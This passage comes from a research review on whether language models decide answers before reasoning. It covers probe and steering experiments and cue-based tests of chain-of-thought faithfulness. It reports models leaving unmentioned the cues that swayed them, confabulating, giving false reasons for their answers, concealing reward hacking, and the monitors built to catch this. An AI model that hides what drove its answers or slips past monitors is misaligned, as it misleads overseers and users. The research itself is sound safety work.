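M is the option named next, F is the final answer, K is the number of options in a puzzle, and E is the average over puzzles. Each bracket is a probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. Guessing M is slightly easier than guessing F because M is always a wrong option, so a probe that has learned only to avoid the right option has K − 1 left to choose from. For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, the brackets are 0.732 and 0.035, a gap of about 0.70.

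The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B named the answer in its conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 0.182, about chance. It was 0.857 one token before the answer and had fallen to 0.389 two tokens after. Someone who probed only the token before the answer could have reported that the model had clearly decided.

A probe could also score near chance because it is too weak to detect the final answer. To check this, Han and colleagues added the vector for the correct candidate to each activation, at full strength, a tenth and about a thirtieth, and retrained the probe each time. On DecisionDepth with Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy was 0.975, 0.317 and 0.249, compared with 0.221 without the added vector. So the probe can detect even a faint trace of the answer, provided the model encodes it the way the experimenters did. The control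 doesn't show whether the probe would find an answer encoded along some other direction.

We also wouldn't expect an early answer on these puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B gets 17.8% of DecisionDepth right without reasoning, the same as guessing, and for Qwen3.5-4B a probe at the end of the prompt did no better than chance. When the models named a wrong option, they had probably not worked out the right one yet. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can find a candidate in the activations with near certainty when the model has made no decision. It doesn't show that probes succeed for the same reason on questions a model can answer at once.

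### A case where the final answer is the stronger signal

On such questions, Han and colleagues got the opposite result. They ran Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on MMLU exam questions and used attention probes, which read all the tokens so far, to predict the next option and the final answer. They fixed the test's rules before generating its data, although two earlier attempts with other models had failed their validity checks. Averaged over 467 questions, the probes were more accurate than always choosing the most common letter, by 23 percentage points for the next option and 63 for the final answer.

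Several checks suggest that the second probe was reading the model's answer. It gained 40 points even at positions where the reasoning had not yet referred to any option by letter. Repeating the most recently mentioned letter would have gained only 17.5 points. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time.

The direction of the difference matters more than its size. The final answer stays the same throughout a piece of reasoning while the next option keeps changing, so a probe that always gave one letter per question could be right every time about the final answer but at most 58% of the time about the next option. The next option was also much harder to predict here than in the DecisionDepth test, because it could be up to 64 tokens away instead of following immediately.

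The two experiments differ in task, model, position, type of probe and use of the reasoning mode, so it is still unclear why they disagree. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model and task by testing two models on both tasks with the same method. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next option did not train reliably with either model, so half of the comparison is missing. They note that this failure is not evidence that the information is absent. On MMLU, an exploratory run found that Qwen3.5-4B's final answer was also the stronger signal, by 36 points at the one layer where the probes worked. Since Qwen3.5-4B gave opposite results on the two tasks, the choice of model probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. A plausible but untested cause is that models can recall the answers to many MMLU questions but have to work out the DecisionDepth puzzles.

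The next-word explanation also fits some earlier results badly. When DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options for "New World Order" three times, Boppana and colleagues' probe stayed above 90% for option B throughout. If the probe had been picking up whichever option came next, it would have switched between letters. The explanation also fits poorly with probes that read the last token of the prompt, because the next words are the opening of the reasoning, which doesn't usually include an answer.

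### Probes that learn the task

A probe might also work out the answer itself. In the sum that begins 17 × 23 − 58, the activations surely contain the numbers from the question. A large enough probe with enough training examples could learn to do the arithmetic and output 517, even if the model had not computed it. Han and colleagues trace this concern to Hewitt and Liang, who in 2019 proposed control tasks to test whether a probe's success reflects the activations or the probe's own capacity. They also cite a 2022 survey by Belinkov, which distinguishes whether a probe can read some information, whether the result is specific to the activations, and whether the model uses that information.

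To test the effect of probe size, they trained four probes of increasing size to predict the answers to DecisionDepth puzzles from activations recorded before the reasoning. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.300 for the smallest probe to 0.959 for the largest, which had 6.3 million parameters. On new puzzles, accuracy stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, close to the 0.176 expected from guessing. The larger probes had memorised the training puzzles, so their high accuracy on those puzzles was misleading.

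A probe that has learned to solve the questions itself could also do well on new ones, so testing on new questions doesn't expose it. The model's mistakes are more useful, since such a probe would tend to give the correct answer where the model gives a wrong one. On MMLU, Qwen3-8B's 102 wrong answers are evidence against the probe solving the questions itself. Using a very simple probe also helps. One that only subtracts two averages can learn little arithmetic, though it can still pick up cues in the wording.

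### Readable answers that the model does not give

A probe may detect a genuine preference that the model later drops. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports a possible example, in which Qwen3-8B was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The car has to be there, so driving is the only sensible answer, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs.

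Jo used an activation oracle instead of a probe. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. From the activations just before the recommendation, the oracle predicted "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in walking, but also in 5 of 6 runs that ended in driving. On unrelated texts, it predicted "walk" only 17% of the time. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it at a late stage.

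Six runs are very few, and there is reason to doubt what the oracle was reading. When it received activations from the passage in which the model recommended driving, it answered "drive" in only three of the six runs. It may lean towards "walk" for any text about this question, and a comparison with unrelated texts wouldn't reveal such a bias. Its answers also depended on how its prompt was worded. On the passages where the model recommended walking, it succeeded in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model would give, but in 11 of 16 when asked whether the model would say walk or drive.

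Readings can also differ from the answer a model would give if stopped at that point. In his study of written additions, Dalton compared two differently trained versions of a model and found that probes could read the carried digits about equally well in both. Yet the answer the models favoured changed substantially during the reasoning and usually became reliably correct only near the end. He recommends checking any early reading against the answer the model favours at that point.

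### Pushing the model towards the other answer

None of these comparisons shows whether a readable state influences the answer. Steering addresses this by adding a vector to the activations while the model writes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a revised version of their study, did this with the same vectors that served as probes. At the layer where the probe worked best, they replaced the activation xₜ at each token t after the prompt with

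xₜ + αw,

where w points from "no" towards "yes" and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". In the earlier invented example, w was (3, −2). Adding it to the "no" activation (1, 3) gives (4, 1), which was one of the "yes" activations.

They steered five ordinary models on questions the models had answered correctly, always towards the wrong answer, with strengths of up to 20 in either direction. They report that this flipped over half of the answers. That figure means little without a control, because a model that guesses between two options after its reasoning has broken down will also flip half of its answers.

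As a control, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations along a random vector of the same length as w and at right angles to it, choosing a new one for each question. This also flipped many answers, but the flip rate tended to level off at around 50%, as expected from guessing. Steering along w flipped more answers than the control for every model and task. The difference was largest for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, mainly because random vectors affected these larger models less.

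The control is probably strict, if anything, because it included questions that the model had originally got wrong, where it may have been less sure of its answer and therefore easier to flip. However, the flip rates leave out runs in which the model failed to give an answer in the required format, and these failures became more common as the steering got stronger.

In the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, however, steering along the probe's direction flipped hardly more answers than a random vector did on any of the four tasks, even Anachronisms, where the probe had predicted the answers well. Cox and colleagues speculate that the answers of reasoning models depend less on this early state and more on the text they have written.

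Another possibility is that the technique doesn't suit this model. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought it needed a different method. Either way, a probe could read the model's answer, but steering along the same direction could not change it.

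### What the steered models wrote

When steering produced a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check whether the reasoning contained false statements and whether the conclusion followed from it. If the reasoning contained a falsehood and the conclusion followed, they called it confabulation. A steered Qwen model wrote that telling on people is "also known as whistleblowing" and generally commendable, and concluded that the action was appropriate. If the statements were true but the conclusion didn't follow, they called it non-entailment. A steered Gemma model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on the stand and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

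They use confabulation to answer the objection that strong steering merely wrecks the model's reasoning. A confabulating model, they argue, has to choose falsehoods that support its conclusion, which takes intact reasoning. They use non-entailment to answer the objection that steering changes the content of the text, which then produces the answer. In non-entailment, the text stays mostly correct and the answer changes anyway.

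How much this helps depends on how common the patterns are. For a random sample of 200 steered answers, GPT-5-mini's verdicts were as follows:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| False statements, and the conclusion does not follow | 108 |
| Confabulation | 47 |
| Non-entailment | 40 |
| Sound reasoning | 5 |

More than half of the sample fell into the category one would expect from a model that can no longer reason properly, and that category's share grew with the strength of the steering. The verdicts are somewhat noisy, since GPT-5-mini gave the same verdict on a second run in only 81.5% of cases.

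Confabulation doesn't rule out the second objection. A vector that makes a model more favourable towards everything could lead it to write that telling on people is commendable, and the verdict would then follow from that sentence. Non-entailment, where the verdict doesn't follow from the written reasoning, is better evidence that something other than the text influenced the verdict. But the vector was still active when the model wrote its verdict, so it could have pushed the model towards "No" then, regardless of whether the model had decided before reasoning.

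### Steering the decision to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the behaviour of reasoning models with a steering vector, which was again a difference between two averages. They took the average activation just before the reasoning in cases where the model went on to call a tool, and subtracted the average from cases where it did not. Adding the vector should encourage a tool call, and subtracting it should discourage one. They tested each direction on 100 cases where the model had originally done the opposite. The benchmarks were When2Call, which tests whether a model knows when to use a tool, and a set built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

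They summarise the flip rates as 7% to 79%, though the weakest push flipped only 3% of decisions in one setting. The table gives the rates for the strongest push.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning, When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning, BFCL | 20% | 27% |
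| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a vector from an unrelated decision between "true" and "false", scaled to a similar size. It flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark. This result is cleaner than the one from random vectors in the yes-or-no tasks, and it makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. However, they tested only one unrelated vector, and they describe adding it only during generation, whereas they also added the tool vector while the model read the prompt.

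Probe accuracy was again a poor predictor of how easily steering could change the decision. Probes predicted GLM-Z1-9B's decisions on When2Call well, but the strongest steering prevented only 11% of its tool calls, about the same as steering a third as strong.

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model writes that it cannot play the song, and the probe puts the probability of a tool call at 0.16. With steering, the model writes that the request is about playing music, not adjusting the volume, but then that the user may mean the volume tool. It sets the volume to 100.

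Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models classify how the steered reasoning differed from the original. The two judges agreed on 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of them, the steered reasoning contained invented facts or assumptions. In the other five, as in the example, the model mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it. The researchers see this as the model rationalising a decision that the steering had imposed.

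Steering against tool calls seldom made the models invent things and more often made them hesitate. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B called the search tool after five sentences when it wasn't steered. With steering, it deliberated over whether the city name needed a state, wrote nearly three times as much, and finally asked the user for more information. With GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, the judges agreed on 39 prevented tool calls, and in 24 of these the reasoning started towards one action and then switched to another. If the vector had fixed the decision before the reasoning began, the text would probably argue for the new action from the start.

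### Changing only the state before the reasoning

The main limitation of both steering studies is that they kept adding the vector throughout the reasoning. The vector could have changed the words at every step, acted directly on the final choice, or both. A flipped answer therefore shows that the direction can influence the answer at some point, but not that the state before the reasoning fixed it. Cox and colleagues' probes read the answer from the activation at the colon, but their steering began with the next token, so it never altered that activation.

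The tool-calling results suggest that steering the later tokens mattered. On When2Call, steering Qwen3-4B induced tool calls 62% of the time when it reasoned first and 29% when it replied at once. If the vector had only replaced a decision the model had already made, it should have worked about as well without reasoning. With reasoning, the vector acted on hundreds more tokens, and each altered sentence could influence the next. The comparison isn't decisive, because the researchers took the vector from activations that preceded reasoning, and it may work less well when the model replies at once.

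Removing a direction has a similar problem. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative (2026)* describes deleting the part of the activations that points towards the answer token. In the most affected combination of model and task, this changed whether the answer was correct in 55% of cases. But a model needs that direction to write the answer, so deleting it could change the output even if the model had decided nothing in advance.

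A direct test would change the activations only at the last token before the reasoning, then let the model continue without further intervention. For example, an experimenter could take a sports question that a model answers "no", add the vector w at that token, and run the model many times. Runs with random vectors of the same size added there would show how often disruption alone flips the answer, and unaltered runs would show how often sampling does. If w flipped the answer much more often than either, the state before the reasoning would have a causal influence on the answer.

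If the answers didn't flip, the result would be harder to interpret. The model can still read the activations at every word of the question and could form the same answer again from them, just as it could retrieve "Canberra" a second time. An experimenter would have to alter the question's activations as well before concluding that no early decision mattered.

No published study appears to have run exactly this test. Some studies have altered the activation at the right position, but without letting the model reason afterwards. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It (2026)* describes overwriting the last activation of the prompt, then immediately measuring the odds of the answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States (2026)* describes copying an activation from a piece of reasoning into the last position of a prompt that asked only for the final answer.

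Kudo and colleagues came closer to testing this when they swapped activations in the question and then let the model write out its steps. The swap seldom changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer. But the model had mostly not worked out these sums in advance, so there was rarely an early decision for the swap to disturb.

Han and colleagues replaced the layer 20 activation at a single position in Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning, just before the model named one candidate, with an activation taken from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. But its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention. Changing what a model is about to write can therefore have almost no effect on its conclusion. Han and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the conclusion is independent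 of the altered state, because the experiment was exploratory and an earlier attempt at steering had failed its own check, changing none of 400 answers.

*One Token Can Be Enough (2026)* reports that steering only the first few tokens, often just one, can affect how a model formats its final answer after reasoning. The steering might have a lasting effect on the model's internal state, or it might change the first words, which might then influence everything after them. A flip in the test with the colon would have the same two possible explanations.

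To tell them apart, the experimenter could alter the activation at the colon again, but give the model the exact text of its original reasoning before it answers. If the answer still changed, the early state would have influenced it without changing the written reasoning. If the answer changed only when the model wrote new reasoning, the influence would have depended on what the model wrote.

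## What do cues that sway the answer but go unmentioned show?

Researchers can change a model's answer by steering its activations, but they can also do it by adding a cue to the prompt, such as an expert's opinion. When a cue sways the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the cue. If it doesn't, the reasoning has left out something that helped produce the answer.

### Asking the same question twice

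The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a cue that points to one option, usually a wrong one. If the answer moves from another option to the cued one, the experimenter counts the cue as having influenced the model and reads the reasoning written with the cue present. The acknowledgement rate is

(switches to the cued option where the reasoning acknowledges the cue) ÷ (all switches to the cued option).

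*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used this design on 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, which made 5,976 pairs of prompts for each cue. One cue was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor, an expert in the subject, believed a particular wrong option was correct. The answer moved to the professor's option in 2,034 pairs (34%). Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the reasoning in these cases and judged that it acknowledged the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer in 1,097 of them (54%). It found no such acknowledgement in the other 937.

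If the professor's opinion did cause the switch, the reasoning in each of these 937 cases leaves out a cause of the answer. But that doesn't tell us when the model settled on its answer, because the opinion could have decided it as soon as the model read the prompt or only several paragraphs into the reasoning.

Reasoning can also change how often a cue sways the answer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, took questions that models had answered correctly without a cue and added a professor's suggestion of a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5 7B followed the suggestion 84% of the time when it answered directly but only 21% of the time when it reasoned first. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning first raised the rate from 16% to 25%.

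### How often models acknowledge cues

The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In one condition, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always A. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

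In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

They also studied reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. According to Young, this training raised the acknowledgement rate modestly at first, and then the rate levelled off. When training instead taught a model to exploit cues for reward, its reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the answer, so explaining where the answer came from did not increase it.

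Young's 12 models had a much higher overall rate than these two, at 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. The increase isn't good evidence that R1 had improved, because Young used a different judging method, may have tested a later version of the model and worded the cues more explicitly. One cue included an instruction to use the information it contained.

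The number of parameters a model uses per token explained only 7% of the variation between models. The type of cue mattered more. The table shows two ways of judging acknowledgement. One uses Claude Sonnet 4's verdict. The other counts any text containing certain keywords, such as "professor suggested", as an acknowledgement and passes the rest to a panel of three language models.

| Cue pointing to a wrong option | Switches to that option | Acknowledged (Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
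|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer expected by the grading system | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from a key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to mention stolen answers and gamed graders, while deferring to an authority or to an earlier answer conflicts with how they learn to present themselves. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

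Accidental switches could explain part of the pattern. A model may change its answer after any change to the prompt, and sometimes it will land on the cued option by chance. A sixth cue, which only reordered the options so that the target came first, was followed by 186 switches to the target in 5,976 pairs. If about as many accidental switches occurred with every cue, they would make up 6% of the switches after the stolen answer key, but 29% of those after the claim about an earlier conversation. Accidental switches involve no influence to acknowledge. If the judge counted all of them as unacknowledged, the true acknowledgment rate for the earlier-conversation cue would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

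The rates for individual models also depend on which cues swayed them. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the professor in 24.2% of cases and the grading system in 96.4%. Its overall rate would therefore change if one of these cues swayed it more or less often, even if it acknowledged each cue at the same rate as before.

A different problem arises when a model rarely uses the cues, because there are then few changed answers to examine and the acknowledgement rate means little, whether high or low. Anthropic has had this problem when testing its own models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes one of its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, as saying that Claude Opus 4 used the cues much less often than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all.

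### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

A planted cue is artificial, and a model might report ordinary influences more reliably. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for unreported influences in plain yes-or-no questions. One question is whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and another, asked separately, is whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. Both can't be true, so a model that answers "yes" to each has contradicted itself.

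They created 7,400 such pairs and had each model answer every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that whole category of questions, such as comparisons of area, leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
- It got the harder question of the pair wrong in the direction of that leaning.

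Suppose a model leans towards "yes" on questions about area. If it answers "yes" ten times out of ten about Buffalo, which is correct, and seven times out of ten about Lota, which is incorrect, its accuracies are 100% and 30%, and the pair counts.

The share of unfaithful pairs was 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens had the lowest share of the newer models, at 3.2%, but its share rose to about 7% with 64,000 tokens. Arcuschin and colleagues found that on some questions, the version with the smaller budget declined to answer because it lacked information, while the version with the larger budget wrote more and eventually invented a reason.

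In one pair of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films. It answered "yes" to one question in all 25 runs and to the reverse question in 23 of 25, giving different dates for the film *Puratchikkaaran* to fit its answers. The researchers interpret such cases as post-hoc reasoning, in which the model picks facts to support a leaning towards "yes".

But further tests showed that the model didn't know the film's release date. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that a question's wording might affect which facts a model recalls, which might then determine the answer. In that case, the model would have guessed a date first and reasoned from it. They think their explanation is more likely because the leanings are systematic and because probes could partly detect them before the reasoning began. As with other early probe results, detecting a leaning doesn't show that it caused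 the answer.

The overall percentages also combine different kinds of error. The researchers read 227 pairs and found that models had altered facts in most of them. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, 84% of the 45 pairs included what they call answer flipping, where the model gives the same reasoning for both questions but fails to reverse its "yes" or "no". A model that reasons correctly and then writes the wrong word hasn't made up an argument for a predetermined answer, so the 16.3% for this model probably reflects careless conclusions more than post-hoc reasoning.

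### What counts as an acknowledgement?

Two people can read the same reasoning and disagree about whether it acknowledges a cue. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares methods of judging on the same 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them, and the combination of keywords and a panel found one in 82.6%, a difference of 12.9 percentage points. Keywords alone gave 74.4%. (That last figure is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by cue implies about 82%.)

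The methods differed most on the professor cue. In 883 cases, the keywords and panel found an acknowledgement where Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened in only two cases. In a typical example, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and writes that it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor, but Sonnet 4 does not, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer.

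Young considers both readings defensible, and which is more useful depends on the purpose. Any mention of the professor would alert someone monitoring a model for signs of outside influence. But the text would mislead someone who wants to know why the model chose B, because it presents B as independently supported even though the model did not choose B when the professor's opinion was absent. An acknowledgement rate meant to measure faithfulness should therefore use the stricter standard.

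The method can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the keywords-and-panel method, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.67, although *Lie to Me* describes them as stable.

The results also depend on which text the judge reads. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final replies. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as models suppressing what they know. A simpler explanation is that final replies are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the reply will usually not learn about the cue.

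A further problem is that the acknowledgement rate ignores false confessions. A model could score 100% by blaming the cue for every answer, including those it would have given anyway. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a score that penalises both errors. A second language model reads the reasoning written with the cue and predicts what the answer would have been without it. The score is

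G = √(recall × specificity),

where recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detects, and specificity is the share of unaffected answers that it recognises as unaffected. If the reasoning always blamed the cue and the second model believed it, recall would be 1 and specificity 0, so G would be 0.

Hase and Potts then trained models to write reasoning that made these predictions easier. This improved the detection of cues by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, but the gain did not carry over to cues that argue against an option. The model had apparently learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than influences in general.

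Steering can also change whether a model mentions a cue. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, steered Gemma-3 12B towards acknowledging cues. On MMLU questions with a professor's opinion, the share of reasoning that mentioned the professor rose from 62% to 89%, while the share of answers that matched the professor's option hardly changed, from 32% to 35%. Among those matching answers, the share with no mention fell from 31% to 5%. Whether the model mentions a cue therefore seems to be partly separate from whether it follows it. (The method worked reliably only on this model, the largest of the three they tested.)

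The same figures show that a mention is weak evidence of influence. After steering, the model mentioned the professor in 89% of cases but chose the professor's option in only 35%, so in at least 54% of cases it mentioned an opinion it didn't follow. Not mentioning a cue is just as ambiguous when the answer stays the same. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67% to 76% of cases and often didn't mention the cue then either. It treats these omissions as hidden unfaithfulness, but if the cue didn't affect the answer, the model had no influence to report.

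### Is it unfaithful to leave out a cue?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges the assumption that written reasoning explains how a model reached its answer. It estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought make this assumption. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that critics have relied too heavily on cues. A huge number of influences affect a model's computation, and any description in words must omit most of them. Reasoning that leaves out the professor might still correctly describe everything else that led to the answer, so Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete rather than unfaithful.

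Zaman and Srivastava first ran the usual test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a professor's opinion, metadata, or black squares that marked an option as the cue. In at least 80% of the cases where the model switched to the cued answer, their judge found no mention of the cue in the reasoning. They then replaced the reasoning in these cases with dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares. Dots can disrupt a model, but taken at face value, these changes mean that some of these models needed the text to reach the cued answer. An unmentioned cue is therefore not a reliable sign that the answer was available from the start. They also find that reasoning can carry part of a cue's influence to the answer without ever mentioning the cue.

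To find out whether models could mention the cue but usually don't bother, they sampled 128 pieces of reasoning per question. They calculated the chance that at least one of k pieces would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here n is the number of samples that switched to the cued option, c is the number of those that mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. With the professor's opinion as the cue, Gemma 3 4B's score reached nearly 0.9 with 16 samples, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares cues, the score barely rose.

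Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning was incomplete and that more attempts bring out the missing part. But this score can only rise with k, whatever the reason for the omissions. If 13 of 100 samples mention the professor, the score for 16 samples is already 0.91. So a model that leaves out the cue about seven times in eight can still score close to 0.9, even though a person normally reads only one piece of reasoning. The flat curves for the other cues could mean that mentions were extremely rare.

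Their judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it detected only 31% of the real ones. These errors would roughly cancel out in the total, but they make the labels on individual texts hard to trust. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test with dots on texts that contained none of the cue's words, they reached the same conclusions.

Their distinction between omission and misreporting is still a good one, and it helps most when the text doesn't mention the professor. It helps less when a model writes that it reached B by its own analysis, because that is a claim about what caused the answer, and the paired prompts suggest that the claim is false.

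### Cues that take work to use

A model can use a cue like "A professor thinks the answer is C" without writing anything about it, because the cue requires no working out. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether the same is true of cues that are hard to use. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B with 131 cues of varying difficulty. One cue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin.

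The questions were math problems with whole-number answers, and each model was given only problems it had failed in all ten earlier attempts. If it got one right with a clue in the prompt, it had almost certainly used the clue, whereas on a multiple-choice test it could have switched to the clue's answer by chance. METR also measured the probability each model assigned to the clue's answer when it had to respond without reasoning. If that was 1% or less, METR classed the clue as requiring reasoning.

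METR used two standards of faithfulness. Under the strict standard, the reasoning has to acknowledge the clue. Under the relaxed standard, it is also enough to show every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This passes the relaxed standard but fails the strict one, because the reasoning includes the steps but gives a false source for the numbers.

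In 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. Under the strict standard, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. So the models almost always wrote out the work they needed to do, but often didn't say why they were doing it. One would expect them to write out the work if they needed the text as working memory.

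A monitor can detect that a model used a clue even when the model doesn't mention it, because a right answer to a very hard problem without a derivation is suspicious. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the model's reasoning, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It also detected about 99% of the runs that used trivial clues, which models often failed to acknowledge.

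These rates would produce many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If a model used a clue in 100 of 10,000 runs, the monitor would catch 99 of them but also wrongly flag about 376 other runs. The test was also easier than real monitoring in one respect. The runs that didn't use a clue had none in the prompt, so the monitor never had to recognise when a model had seen a clue but solved the problem without it.

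METR also had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. A prompt that pushes a model to use a clue may also make it more likely to mention the clue. METR tried to counter this with prompts that encouraged the models to hide their reasoning, and reports that the results were robust to these modest attempts.

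## When does an unmentioned cue take effect?

Researchers have two main accounts of when an unmentioned cue changes a model's answer. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and adds that a professor thinks it is Sydney.

On the early-decision account, the model settles on Sydney as soon as it has read the prompt and then writes reasoning to justify that answer. On the nudging account, the model has no fixed answer at that point, but the professor's opinion makes it slightly more likely to write that Sydney is the largest city and slightly less likely to check where parliament sits. Many such choices add up until Sydney looks like the natural conclusion. In both cases, the model answers Sydney without mentioning the professor.

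### Predicting a switch before any reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of an early decision in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They took multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and asked each one without a cue, then once for every option with a cue pointing to that option. The cue was an expert's opinion, a tag marking the "correct choice", or an answer that the experimenters had placed in the model's own earlier reply. They labelled each response by comparing the two answers:

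| Label | Answer without the cue | Answer with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Another option | The cued option |
| Resistant | Another option | The same other option |
| Aligned | The cued option | The cued option |

Few responses switched to an option that was neither the original answer nor the cued one. This suggests that the cue caused most of the motivated responses, because accidental switches would land on other options too.

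For the expert and tag cues, Mirtaheri and Belkin discarded reasoning that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They then trained probes on the activations just before the first token of reasoning. The probes separated motivated responses from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, the questions and the cue.

They also compared the probes with a monitor, GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the complete reasoning and the answer. The task was to tell motivated responses from aligned ones, among only those that gave the cued option. The early probes did about as well as the monitor, and probes at the end of the reasoning did better. Matching GPT-5-nano is a modest achievement, because it is a small model.

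### Why a predictable switch need not be a decision

In the comparison with the monitor, every response ended with the cued option. Motivated and aligned responses differ only in what the model answers in a separate run without the cue. To tell them apart, the probe must therefore detect something beyond the model's chosen option, such as whether the model would have favoured the cued option anyway.

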